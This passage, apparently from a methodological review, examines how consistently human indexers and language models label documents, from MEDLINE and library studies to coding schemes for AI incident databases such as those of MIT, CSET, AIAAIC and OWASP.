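The library later made a similar comparison between its human indexers and its indexing software, on 673,125 articles. Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman (2017), in *12 years on*, put the two sets of results side by side:

| Kind of term | Example | Two human indexers, 1983 | Human and software, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check tags | "Male" | 74.7% | 62.0% |
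| Places | "Paris" | 56.6% | 41.5% |
| Other main headings | "Lung" | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| All of these | | 55.4% | 40.9% |

Check tags are standard terms for things like species, sex and age group, which indexers have to consider for every article. Indexers are less likely to miss an item on a fixed list than a topic buried in the discussion section, and there is little room for interpretation in whether the patients were male. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, though, because "Humans" fits a large share of medical articles, and Hooper's measure doesn't correct for that.

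Funk and Reid also found that indexers agreed more on an article's central concepts than on peripheral points. Moreno Fernández, Izquierdo Alonso and colleagues, in *Consistency between indexers in the LILAC database*, give a figure of 61.1 per cent for MEDLINE's principal terms, which is probably the figure for central concepts. This helps people who search by an incident's main subject more than those looking for recurring failures, because the central concept of a story about a wrongful arrest is the arrest, and the technical failure may get one sentence near the end.

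Consistency also varied with subject matter. Articles with high consistency had more than their share of terms for anatomy, organisms, and chemicals and drugs, while those with low consistency had more terms from categories such as techniques, psychology and health care. Bones and bacteria have clearer boundaries than most social and psychological concepts. The article's language and length had no effect.

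MEDLINE indexers can attach a subheading to a main heading, as in "Lung/abnormalities". Adding subheadings lowered consistency, and indexers agreed more often on the subheading alone than on the subheading attached to a particular heading. For example, two indexers might both notice that an article was about abnormalities but disagree about what was abnormal.

These results come from one of the best-run indexing operations in the world, with highly trained staff and careful quality control. Consistency is mostly lower elsewhere. Moreno Fernández and colleagues searched LILACS, a Latin American and Caribbean health database to which almost 600 libraries contribute, for records with the term "Mexico". They found 97 documents that had two records each. Average consistency was 32 per cent over all terms and 37 per cent for main terms. Even these figures overstate consistency, because nearly all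 the records shared the search term "Mexico".

The scoring rule greatly affected their figures for secondary terms, such as subheadings. Consistency for these terms was at first 50 per cent, higher than for the main terms. But in 43 of the 97 pairs neither indexer had used any secondary terms, and the researchers had counted this as perfect agreement. Among the other 54 pairs, consistency was 9.5 per cent. The same rule could overstate agreement between AI incident coders when both leave an optional field blank.

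### One vocabulary, different habits

Two organizations that share a vocabulary can still label documents differently. Reich and Biever compared indexing by the Commonwealth Agricultural Bureaux, a publisher of agricultural abstracts, and the US National Agricultural Library, and found consistency of 24 per cent in one sample and 45 per cent in another. They attributed the disagreements partly to the very specific vocabulary and partly to differences in policy, in which concepts indexers chose, and in how many terms they gave each document.

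Differences in how many terms indexers assign can be enough to keep consistency low. *Inter-indexer consistency in graphic materials indexing at the National Library of Wales* (Vaughan Hughes and Rafferty, 2011) compared the terms that different indexers at one library chose from a controlled vocabulary to describe identical images. The indexers averaged 3.8 terms per image, but individual averages ran from 2.5 to 4.7. Even if the indexer who used the fewest terms always chose terms that the one who used the most had also chosen, their consistency by Hooper's measure would be only 2.5/4.7, or 53 per cent. The measured consistency ranged from 10.8 to 48.0 per cent.

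Consistency differed little between photographs and other images. Indexers who assigned more terms tended to be more consistent, although this was a small study at a single institution. Indexers also have to work out what an image is about, as they do with a vague news story, which may be one reason the lowest figure is so low.

### What makes indexers more consistent

The obvious remedy for inconsistent indexing is a vocabulary with clear definitions and a hierarchy that shows how terms relate. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva tested this by building three versions of one vocabulary for library science. The first was a plain list of terms with their synonyms, the second was a standard thesaurus, which also showed broader and narrower terms, and the third was a thesaurus that defined every term. Fifty-four students and nine professionals, none of whom had used any of the versions before, each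 indexed three abstracts with one version.

| Average consistency | Plain list | Standard thesaurus | Thesaurus with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 34.2% | 26.5% | 31.9% |
| Professionals | 55.7% | 31.3% | 23.7% |

The plain list produced the most consistent indexing overall, but mostly because of the professionals, and only three professionals used each version. Each of the three belonged to two of the three pairs compared, so one unusual indexer could have distorted two-thirds of the comparisons for a version. Among the students, consistency was about two percentage points higher with the list than with the thesaurus with definitions. Giving half credit for near misses raised all of these figures.

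Still, there is no sign that definitions helped much. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva describe similar experiments from 1998 by Michèle Hudon, in which definitions did not make novices more consistent when all terms were counted. On the main term alone, novices with definitions were more consistent for seven of twelve documents, which is close to what chance would produce.

Neither experiment could distinguish between two causes of disagreement. Indexers may have understood the abstract differently, or they may have understood it the same way but chosen different terms for it. Definitions should help only with the choice of terms, so a database editor who responds to every coding dispute by lengthening the definitions may be addressing the wrong cause.

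Suggesting terms to indexers looks more promising. *HIVEing* (White, Willis and Greenberg, 2014) tested HIVE, software that reads a document and proposes terms from several controlled vocabularies. According to *The HIVE Impact* (White, Willis and Greenberg, 2012), an earlier account of the project, the 31 participants were librarians, programmers and other information professionals. They first made up keywords for scientific records without help, then judged which of the software's suggestions were relevant. Consistency rose by 25 per cent on Hooper's measure and 22 per cent on Rolling's.

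The participants switched from free words to controlled terms at the same time as they switched from working alone to working with the software's suggestions, so the experiment can't show which change helped. People also agree more easily when they tick items on a list than when they write their own. If the software leaves out an important concept, everyone who relies on it may leave it out too.

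An older comparison in Mork and colleagues' table found a smaller difference. In 1981, Marcetich and Schuyler reported consistency of 39 per cent for manual indexing and 43 per cent for indexing by computer, with 50 articles in each group.

None of these studies compared trained indexers with similar untrained ones, so their evidence on training is indirect. In Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva's study, professionals were far more consistent than students when using the plain list, but less consistent than students when using the thesaurus with definitions. LILACS has a central body that trains staff across the region, and its indexers all use the same thesaurus, yet they agreed on little more than a third of their main terms. Without training, agreement may well have been even lower.

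The best evidence on indexing rules probably comes from MEDLINE's check tags. Indexers have to consider these for every article, and they assign them more consistently than other terms, although check tags also cover unusually concrete points. Reich and Biever's results suggest that it also helps to set a rough number of terms for each document.

### Controlled terms and free words

The case for a controlled vocabulary starts with evidence that people name things inconsistently. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, asked people to name things in several domains, including text-editing operations and recipes. Two people chose the same word for the same thing less than 20 per cent of the time. A computer system that recognized only its designer's favourite word for each item would therefore fail 80 to 90 per cent of new users.

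Their preferred solution was to accept every word people use for a thing. This is a compromise between the two camps, because users can type whatever they like but someone has to maintain the table that connects their words to the thing.

The Cranfield tests, which Cyril Cleverdon ran in England from the late 1950s, weakened the case for elaborate vocabularies. In the first round, as Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva describe it, three indexers indexed 18,000 documents using four systems: a library classification, an alphabetical subject index, a faceted scheme and "uniterms" (single words). Each test question came from a particular document, and a search succeeded if it found that document. All four systems succeeded roughly 74 to 82 per cent of the time, and the simple uniterms did at least as well as the rest.

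One possible objection is that a question written from a document tends to reuse its words. In a second round in the 1960s, Cleverdon used a smaller collection of 1,400 papers and had people judge which were relevant to each question. Single words taken from the papers again did best, ahead of the controlled terms.

A 1998 study of library catalogues by Henk Voorbij, described in Gross and Taylor's *What Have We Got to Lose?*, found the opposite. Searchers looked for books on the same topics twice, first by words in the title and then by controlled subject terms. Recall was 48.2 per cent with title words and 86.9 per cent with subject terms. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Cleverdon's indexers took their words from research papers, which use technical terms fairly uniformly, while Voorbij's title searches relied on the titles of humanities and social science books,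 which can be allusive.

Gross and Taylor then asked what would happen if libraries stopped paying for subject headings. They took 227 searches that users had typed into one university's catalogue in March 2000 and ran them in the much larger catalogue of the University of Pittsburgh. For each search, they counted the records that matched only because a search word appeared in a subject heading. The search "metal sculpture" found 19 records, 7 of which it would have missed without the headings.

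Over the 186 searches with usable results, the average loss was 35.9 per cent and the median 30.2 per cent. Nearly a third of the searches would have lost at least half of their hits. "Businesswomen" would have lost 171 of its 173 hits, presumably because few titles contain that word. These figures leave out foreign-language books, for which English headings matter even more. With all languages included, the loss for "literature brazil" rose from 33.2 to 56.7 per cent.

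Gross and Taylor counted hits without judging whether they were relevant. They thought that a high proportion of the lost records were probably relevant, since a cataloguer had decided that each book was about the subject, but they did not test this.

They also repeated some searches after the library had added tables of contents to many of its records. The added text raised recall and lowered precision. A search for "geometric patterns", which had returned nothing before, now returned more than 50 records, but 8 of the first 10 looked irrelevant. "Morning after pill" returned two records, one of them for a book of poems that included "Morning", "After St. John of the Cross" and "Blue Pill".

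Gross and Taylor report that Jennifer Rowley's 1994 review divided the debate into four eras. Librarians first introduced controlled vocabularies, then ran experiments to find the best one. Next, they largely concluded from case studies that searching works best when controlled and uncontrolled vocabularies are used in parallel. Finally, they turned to systems for untrained users.

The advice to keep both controlled terms and free words has lasted because the two methods fail in different cases. Searching by controlled term misses a document if the vocabulary lacks the concept or the indexer overlooked it. Searching by free words can find topics too new or too narrow to have a heading, as "geometric patterns" was, but it misses documents that use a different word.

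### Full text and machine indexing

Much of this evidence dates from when computers could search little more than titles and headings. Full-text search is much more likely to find the user's word somewhere in a document, but the word is also much more likely to be there by accident.

Embedding search goes further by using a model to convert each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search returns the texts whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A search for "hiring algorithm" can find an article on "résumé-screening software" that contains neither word. This solves much of the problem that Furnas and his colleagues described, and so removes one of the main arguments for having people assign controlled terms.

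Searching by similarity still leaves room for argument about counts, because every document is similar to the query to some degree and the total depends on the cut-off the user chooses. In *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs*, Smalheiser, Menke and colleagues (2026) suggest an approach that would make it possible to count without a cut-off. Instead of a yes or no, their software gives each article a probability that a human curator would assign a particular label. Of 100 articles with a score of 0.5, a curator should label about 50. If the scores are accurate in this sense, their sum estimates the number of labelled articles. The estimate would still reflect any mistakes the curators make.

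Since April 2022, software has done the first round of indexing for every MEDLINE record, and people review only some of them. Human indexing cost around 10 dollars per article and took two to three months. MEDLINE added almost 1.3 million indexed records in 2023.

Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, checked 711 of the automatically indexed records from early 2023. Two librarians listed each article's main concepts before seeing the software's terms. The indexing was deficient in some way in 47 per cent of records, and it missed a significant concept entirely in 43 per cent. An article about flu vaccination after heart attacks and similar events had no term for cardiovascular disease. Another, on chronic urticaria, abbreviated the condition to "CU" and was given the term "Copper".

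The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show that people would have done better. The library replaced that software with a neural network in 2024. According to Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, the new system is much better but not yet fully equivalent to human indexers, and about a third of records still need human correction.

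Researchers who write systematic reviews, which are supposed to include all the evidence on a question, have stopped relying on MEDLINE's labels for study designs. Smalheiser and colleagues report that these researchers instead run very broad searches and screen thousands of titles and abstracts, increasingly with language models. Reading everything is a reasonable substitute for good labels if the reader knows what to look for.

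### Consistency and retrieval

Moreno Fernández and colleagues call consistency one of the most controversial topics in indexing, though they say most researchers in the field believe it makes searches work better. The consistency experiments compared lists of terms, and the retrieval experiments mostly compared vocabularies, so neither kind directly tests whether more consistently indexed documents are easier to find.

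Indexing consistency gives a rough estimate of the share of relevant articles a search would find. When two indexers' lists are equally long, Rolling's measure is the chance that a term on one list is also on the other. MEDLINE's 48.2 per cent for main headings on Hooper's measure converts to about 65 per cent on Rolling's. A searcher who entered the one heading they would have used as a second indexer would therefore find roughly 65 per cent of the articles they wanted. If the search required two such headings, and the indexers' choices were independent, they would find about 42 per cent (0.65 × 0.65). For Reich and Biever's less consistent sample, the equivalent figures would be about 39 and 15 per cent.

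This is probably the best reason to care about consistency in an incident database, where someone looking for a recurring failure will often search for a harm label and a cause label together. It also fits Cleverdon's analysis of the first Cranfield test. He traced most failed searches to mistakes by indexers and searchers rather than to the choice of vocabulary.

But the calculation assumes that searchers would choose labels similar to the indexers'. The urticaria article illustrates Cooper's objection. The software that indexed it also left out any term for patient education, the article's purpose. A second run would presumably have produced the same terms, and a search on patient education would still have missed the article.

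### From articles to incidents

Some of these findings should apply to AI incidents, because they concern people matching a text to a list. Coders will probably agree more on questions they must answer for every incident than on labels they have to think of themselves, and more on which company was involved than on whether a system lacked "robustness". Two teams using the same taxonomy can produce very different data if one assigns two labels per incident and the other assigns five.

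The consistency figures themselves don't apply to coding AI incidents, because the tasks are different. An indexer needs only the text to label what it discusses, while a coder uses the text as evidence about an event. An indexer could correctly label a news story on Amazon's recruiting tool "hiring" and "sex discrimination" whether or not recruiters ever used the tool. A coder deciding whether the tool harmed anyone needs to know whether recruiters used it, and the published accounts differ on this.

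Smalheiser and colleagues distinguish labels for what a medical article discusses from labels for what it is, such as a randomized trial. Assigning the second kind is closer to incident coding, and human indexers did it well when the category was clearly defined. In an earlier analysis, the same group estimated that indexers had missed only about 3 per cent of randomized trials and had wrongly applied the label about 5 per cent of the time. This is close to a best case, since researchers who run a randomized trial usually say so, whereas companies seldom explain why their product failed.

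Indexers applied vaguer categories less consistently. A case report describes one or a few patients, while a case series usually describes more. MEDLINE's definition of a case report doesn't distinguish between the two, and indexers have put many series under "Case Reports". They also apply "Cross-Sectional Studies" both to studies with that design and to reviews that discuss such studies. An incident database would have the same problem if it gave one label both to a deepfake fraud and to an article about deepfake fraud in general.

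Correct labels can still produce a misleading count if the scheme puts related categories in different places. A cohort study, which follows a group of people over time, is a kind of observational study. But MEDLINE keeps the labels "Cohort Studies" and "Observational Study" in separate hierarchies, so a search for "Observational Study" doesn't automatically include articles labelled "Cohort Studies". In January 2026, 367,604 articles had the label "Cohort Studies", and only 15,961 of them also had the label "Observational Study". A count of observational studies based on that label alone would miss most of the cohort studies.

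Incident coders choose from a few dozen categories, while medical indexers choose from more than 27,000 terms. Having fewer options should make agreement easier, but having to infer harm and cause from incomplete reports should make it harder. The library experiments don't show which effect is larger, so finding out how often incident coders agree requires testing them on actual incidents.

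## Tests of how consistently AI incidents are coded

Most tests of agreement in coding AI incidents are small and recent, and the people who ran them had usually built the scheme or software being tested. The broadest, a pilot the MIT AI Risk Initiative published in June 2026, covered five schemes and compared language models with people.

### Two reviewers and eight models

MIT's tracker depends on a language model to code incidents, so the group tested whether models do this as reliably as experts. Two reviewers with AI research backgrounds independently read the AI Incident Database's reports on 10 incidents, one from each of MIT's seven domains and one more from each of the three most common. They followed the same instructions as the models and had to ignore anything they knew from elsewhere.

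The reviewers labelled each incident under five schemes. Three came from MIT: its causal taxonomy, its domains and its subdomains. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), an earlier account of the tracker, describes the other two. One rates severity separately for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and harm to democratic norms. The other assigns one of the EU AI Act's risk levels (unacceptable, high, limited or minimal).

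The reviewers' quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for EU risk level. The severity figure is poor, since quadratic weights penalize small disagreements only lightly. It comes from 100 ratings of only 10 incidents, so one confusing news story could have affected ten ratings.

The EU figure comes from 10 ratings. Quadratic weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation coefficient, and a correlation of 0.56 across 10 data points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. The pilot therefore can't show that the EU levels were easier to code than severity, or even that the reviewers agreed on them more than chance would predict.

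The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label for every rating. The researchers compared eight models with these consensus labels, using the agreement between the two reviewers as the baseline.

All eight models comfortably beat the baseline on the causal taxonomy, and most roughly matched it on domains. On subdomains, the models that fell short missed the baseline by about 10 percentage points, or one incident. Several beat it on harm severity. The clear failure was the EU risk level, where four models (Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B) had negative kappas, meaning they agreed with the consensus less often than chance would predict.

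A coder who picked levels at random would get a negative kappa about half the time, so a negative value is consistent with guessing. Across all the models and prompts, 57 per cent of wrong levels were too low and 43 per cent were too high. The MIT group's explanation, that the models had trouble telling the levels apart, fits this split better than a consistent misreading of the law does.

To fix the problem, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning, especially where the models disagreed with the consensus, and suggest clarifications to the instructions. They tested its five suggestions separately and then together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five schemes.

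This evidence is much weaker than it sounds, because the researchers based the clarifications on errors in these 10 incidents and then tested them on the same 10. Picking the best of six revised prompts would also tend to raise the score even if none of the clarifications helped. How well the revised prompt works on new incidents is still unknown. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study with more incidents and a separate set of human-coded incidents for checking the tracker's performance.

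The pilot's human baseline is also too easy to beat, because it measures how often the two reviewers agree with each other, while the model is scored against their consensus. Suppose the reviewers agree on 7 incidents out of 10 and settle each of the other 3 by adopting one reviewer's label. On average, each reviewer then matches the consensus on 8.5 incidents. A model that matches it on 7 would meet the baseline while doing worse than the average reviewer. Scoring the reviewers this way slightly favors them, because they wrote the consensus themselves.

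The researchers also ran each model three times on the same incidents to see whether it gave the same labels each time. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94 per cent across the five schemes, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69 per cent. Haiku was nevertheless among the three models that most clearly beat the baseline on harm severity. If the tracker used a model whose labels varied as much as Haiku's, rerunning it could change a chart even if there were no new incidents.

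Mylius estimated from earlier spot checks, in 2025, that around 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. These differences were more common for harms that coders had to interpret than for harms they could count. The tracker's severity step used only a structured list of harms, because commentary in the original news reports had contributed to wrong ratings.

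Chen, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Incidents Classification*, compared GPT-4's labels with manual coding of 17 incidents. With early prompts, GPT-4 sometimes produced categories that were not in the taxonomy. Adding worked examples brought its labels closer to the human ones. Asking it to reason step by step helped a good deal when the prompt included examples, but made little difference otherwise. The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the labels in both this study and the MIT pilot, so a count produced by a language model needs a record of the prompt as well as the model.

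### Many annotators, many harms

The AIAAIC Repository's volunteers used disagreement between coders to revise their definitions. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes nine rounds of coding between February and April 2024, in which a working group made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. Their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident and drew a diagram of who had chosen what. The group then discussed the incidents that people had coded differently.

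This is a sensible way to write a taxonomy, but a poor test of how consistently people can apply it. If alpha, the measure of agreement, rose from round to round, the definitions might have improved, or the volunteers might have learned one another's habits. The group could only tell which by testing the taxonomy with people who had not taken part, and it had not yet done so.

The taxonomy also leaves a lot of room for disagreement. It has nine types of harm and 69 specific harms, and annotators can assign as many as they like to one incident. Some harms overlap on purpose. "Personal health deterioration" is a physical harm and "damage to public health" is a societal one, so an incident that makes many people ill probably belongs under both. Annotators can therefore differ in how many harms they list, just as library indexers differed in how many terms they assigned.

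One of the group's rules probably does make coding more consistent. Annotators mark each harm as "actual" or "potential", and a harm is actual only if the sources explicitly state that it occurred. Annotators can check this by reading the sources, without working out what really happened.

CSET put even more effort into making its coders consistent. It assigns two annotators and a peer reviewer to every incident and checks a random selection before publication, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. The coding form also breaks large judgements into smaller questions. For example, before deciding whether harm was to be expected, an annotator answers eight questions about the setting, such as whether the system could affect physical objects and whether users had the product.

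Paeth and colleagues report that these questions, along with repeated work on definitions and examples, reduced but did not eliminate variation between annotators. They attribute some of the remaining variation to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. These differences matter most for intangible harms, where it is also inherently hard to tell whether a harm definitely occurred or only could have.

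The form lets annotators answer "maybe" or "unsure" to many questions. Under its rules, annotators record discrimination only when there is clear evidence and mark "unsure" when accounts conflict. Accounts of Amazon's recruiting tool conflict, so it would probably be marked "unsure". The MIT tracker's scheme has no such option at the domain level, so the same case counts as discrimination there.

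Disagreement can come from faulty definitions as well as from culture or missing facts. Four of the CSET questions ask whether an incident was a test, and some of their published definitions contradict themselves. Under the definition for a developer's test in operational conditions, annotators should answer "yes" if the conditions were controlled and "no" if they were controlled. Under the one for a user's test in controlled conditions, they should answer "no" if the conditions were "controlled or non-controlled", which covers every case. Most annotators would presumably ignore the definition and answer the question in the heading. But two careful people could easily handle such a mistake differently, and more training in applying the definitions would not help.

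### Higher agreement on responses and causes

Other researchers have found much higher agreement than the MIT pilot did. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied what companies, courts and regulators did after an incident. They took 9,705 records from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, each represented by one news article. GPT-5-mini listed the responses reported in each article, then gave each record up to five labels from a scheme with 32 subcategories.

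To check the model's labels, two people independently coded 300 of the records without seeing them. Their agreement was 0.76 by kappa, pooled over all the subcategories, and 66 per cent by Hooper's measure. They gave exactly the same set of labels to only 81 records (27 per cent).

The pooled figure obscures weak agreement in some categories. For "Conflict of Interest Protections", the two annotators' kappa was only 0.17. The model's kappa with the first annotator was also low in that category, at 0.21, but its kappa with the second annotator was at least 0.61 in every category. The second annotator and the model therefore apparently understood the label similarly, while the first annotator understood it differently.

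Neither the annotators nor the model saw definitions of the categories. Popchanovska and colleagues had written detailed rules for borderline cases, such as how to code a shutdown followed by a return to service, but left them out of the instructions. The kappa of 0.76 therefore measures how similarly people interpret the category names. The researchers acknowledge that it does not show whether the labels follow the definitions.

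The annotators also read the model's list of responses rather than the articles, so this test could not catch anything the model had left out or misreported. In a separate check, another language model compared 375 extracted statements with their sources and found 87 per cent faithful. Most of the others had dropped a hedge or an attribution. That can matter a good deal, since "the company said it would fix the problem" is a weaker claim than "the company fixed the problem".

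A test of agreement can miss an error that both annotators make. In one recorded incident, ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his sons. The record has a label for restricting an AI system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news-summary tool. Two annotators who saw the suspension in the list of responses might well both have applied the label.

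Engineers at Microsoft reached even higher agreement on a narrower task. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious incidents in a cloud service that runs language models for customers. The team sorted the incidents into four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine that runs the model, and operations. Two people first labelled about a fifth of the incidents using a draft rulebook, settled their disagreements and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each, with access to postmortems, logs and monitoring data.

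A second labelling of only 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00. If these incidents had the same mix of causes as the full set, 29 matching labels would give a kappa of 0.89 and 28 would give 0.83. The full set contained only 6 operational failures, so a random sample of 31 would include about one. The test shows that engineers could agree on the common causes, but it provides almost no evidence of whether they could agree on operational failures.

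Some of the agreement came from the engineers' convention of choosing whichever cause appeared first in the summary when an incident had several. Two people who follow this rule will agree even if the summary lists the causes in no particular order. The rule is reasonable for routing work to teams, but it can hide a failure that often contributes to incidents and is rarely mentioned first.

These incidents were also mostly timeouts and server errors, while the AI Incident Database normally excludes outages. Its coders have to decide whether a system discriminated against someone, usually without logs.

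*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports that an outside engineer used Bajaj's six failure classes to label 20 incidents and matched Bajaj's label every time, giving a kappa of 1.00. The engineer worked from incident descriptions and class definitions, without seeing Bajaj's labels. But the engineer had also written a paper on AI failures that the study cites, so the two may have thought about the subject in similar ways. Matching on 20 out of 20 incidents is also compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 86 per cent.

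The engineer noticed that four of the 20 were ambiguous. In two, a model had made up legal advice or citations. These could be classed under model behaviour because of their mechanism or under safety and compliance because of their consequence, and both coders went by the consequence. In Bajaj's data, a case in which a model hallucinated a call to a software tool falls under a third class, integration failures. Someone looking for hallucinations would have to search at least two classes, even though the coders agreed on everything.

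### Correcting 6,639 machine labels

In the largest study, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) tried to measure the errors in machine coding and remove them from the counts. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a ranked list of risks for applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson compared this expert ranking with 6,639 labelled incidents, 6,297 from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC. Three models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each assigned an incident to one of 20 categories or marked it as out of scope.

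A human reviewer then checked samples of the labels. Precision, the share of labels that were correct, ranged from 93 per cent for prompt injection and one other category to 13 per cent for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. It was 31 per cent for "Hidden Context Exposure", partly because attackers often expose a system's hidden instructions to write a better prompt injection, so the same incident can look like either.

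Precision and recall together give a simple correction:

estimated true count = recorded count × precision / recall

Suppose 100 incidents have a label, precision is 31 per cent and recall is 50 per cent. Then 31 of the labels are right, and these are half of the true cases, so the estimated true count is 62. Precision is easier to measure than specificity for a rare category, but it changes with how common the failure is, so last year's figure may not apply to this year's incidents.

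Lambros and Wilson used a Bayesian version of this correction, which carries the uncertainty about precision and recall through to the final ranking. They describe the corrections for low-precision categories as upward, which is misleading because correcting for low precision can only lower a count. Any increase comes from correcting for low recall.

For many categories, the corrected count depended more on assumptions than on data. The 323 direct checks of precision covered only incidents from the vulnerability databases, so for AIAAIC incidents the model started from an average precision of 50 per cent. For 16 of the 20 categories, there was also no direct measurement of recall on AIAAIC incidents, so the model started from about 1 per cent. Without further adjustment, these two assumptions would turn one recorded case into an estimate of about 50. Most categories ended up with a plausible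 range of ten or more places in a ranking of 20, which is too wide to be very useful.

The reference labels are uncertain too. One of the project's authors judged all 1,200 incidents in the reference set, first without seeing the models' votes and then with them. The first judgement differed from the models' consensus in about 900 cases (75 per cent), and the final judgement differed in 553. So in at least 347 cases, the reviewer switched to the models' label after seeing it. The reviewer may have noticed something they had missed, or may have deferred to the models. The study had no second reviewer to help show which.

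The study also contradicts itself about incidents that fit no category. In one place it reports that the models' consensus put 2,394 incidents out of scope. Elsewhere it states that the classifier behind the ranking never uses the out-of-scope label and gives every incident a category, including the 38 per cent of the reference set that belongs in none. If the second account is right, a large share of the incidents in the raw counts should not be there.

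Even so, the classifier ranked the categories by frequency in nearly the same order as the reviewer did, with a correlation of 0.92. This is plausible because many labels can be wrong without changing the ranking much when some categories are far larger than others. The result is somewhat reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which problems are common, but much less so for someone tracking whether a small category is growing.

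Some of the inconsistency came from overlapping categories. A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits the scheme's categories for misinformation, deliberate abuse of AI and attacks through a visual medium. Whichever category the models favour gains incidents that could have gone to the other two. In a separate test on 46 incidents that another OWASP group had collected, machine coding reproduced only 26 per cent of the label assignments.

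### Why some tests found more agreement

The table compares the tests that give a kappa for two sets of human labels.

| Test | What coders decided | Incidents | What they read | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Severity of ten kinds of harm | 10 | News reports | 0.31 (weighted) |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | EU risk level, out of 4 | 10 | News reports | 0.56 (weighted) |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Responses, from 32 labels | 300 | A model's list of responses | 0.76 (pooled) |
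| Ranganathan and colleagues | Root cause, out of 4 | 31 | Internal records | 0.89 |
| Bajaj | Failure class, out of 6 | 20 | Incident descriptions | 1.00 |

The results in the table are consistent with harm and law being hard to code and technical causes being easy, but the tests differ in too many other ways for the table to establish this. It may still be true, because coding severity requires a judgment about how bad something is, intangible harm depends on social norms, and a legal category depends on a statute that the news story probably doesn't mention.

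Coders choosing among 32 labels had a higher kappa than coders choosing among four EU risk levels, although the two kappas measure different things. The number of categories therefore doesn't explain the differences in agreement. Training may explain some of them, since Microsoft's engineers knew the service well and had a rulebook that colleagues had already tested. But CSET's annotators also had carefully developed instructions and still disagreed.

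Full records can't be the whole explanation either, because Popchanovska and colleagues' annotators had no internal records, only a few sentences per incident. But for them, as for the coders in the last two rows, someone else had already worked out what happened. A model had extracted the responses, engineers had written postmortems, and Bajaj had assembled the descriptions. The coders mostly had to match a short account to a list, which is closer to what a library indexer does, whereas MIT's reviewers had to establish the facts from news reports and then judge them.

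If this is right, high agreement may partly mean that the disagreement happened at an earlier step that nobody measured. Two people who extracted the responses from an article themselves might have produced different lists. One could test this by having the same coders label the same incidents, half from the original reports and half from summaries. None of these studies did so.

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, because the coders and the incidents stay the same. Popchanovska and colleagues' annotators agreed well on most categories but poorly on one. In the OWASP corpus, precision was lowest mainly for categories that closely resembled others. Mylius found more variation on harms that coders interpret than on harms they count. These results all suggest that unclear boundaries between categories cause many of the errors.

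The MIT pilot group calls the causal taxonomy the easiest scheme for the models because all eight comfortably beat the human baseline. That baseline is the agreement between two people, so a scheme on which the reviewers often disagreed would have a low baseline and could look easier for the models than it is.

### Language models as coders

The MIT AI Risk Initiative concluded that language models code incidents about as accurately as people do and are a viable way to code them at scale. Few organisations could pay experts to read every report about 1,600 incidents, let alone reread them whenever a scheme changes.

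Popchanovska and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can code incidents accurately. The model's kappa was 0.84 with one annotator and 0.88 with the other, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.76. A model that was more accurate than either annotator would produce this pattern. For example, if two people were each right on 80 per cent of incidents and a model on 90 per cent, with independent errors, the two people would both be right on 64 per cent, while the model and either person would both be right on 72 per cent.

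But a model that had only learned the most common interpretation of each category name would produce the same pattern. The coders had no definitions, so disputed cases may have had no right answer. The model may also have had an advantage because it was labelling sentences it had written itself.

A model's agreement with consensus labels is even weaker evidence of accuracy when the reviewers disagreed at first. On harm severity, MIT's reviewers started from a kappa of 0.31 and ended with a single set of labels. Two other reviewers could have ended with a different set. A model that matched the first set would then look accurate in one study and inaccurate in the other, even if it gave the same labels in both. More capable models will probably read a statute more carefully than those in the pilot did, but they still couldn't match both sets.

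Using one model to code every incident also changes the kind of error in a database. Suppose 40 incidents share a failure mode. Human coders with different habits might put 24 under the right label and scatter the other 16 across several wrong ones. A model that consistently misreads the definition would put all 40 under the same wrong label. A search for the right label would find 24 of the incidents if people had coded them and none if the model had.

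The model's mistake could still be the less harmful one, because it keeps the incidents together. Forty similar cases in a small category will stand out even if the category has the wrong name, and someone who reads them will see what they have in common. In MIT's largest subdomain, the same cases would probably go unnoticed.

Shared errors do more harm when people use one source to check another. If several databases used the same model to code incidents, their counts would tend to agree whether or not they were right. Opus 4.6's self-consistency of 94 per cent would make a misreading it repeats look like a reliable result.

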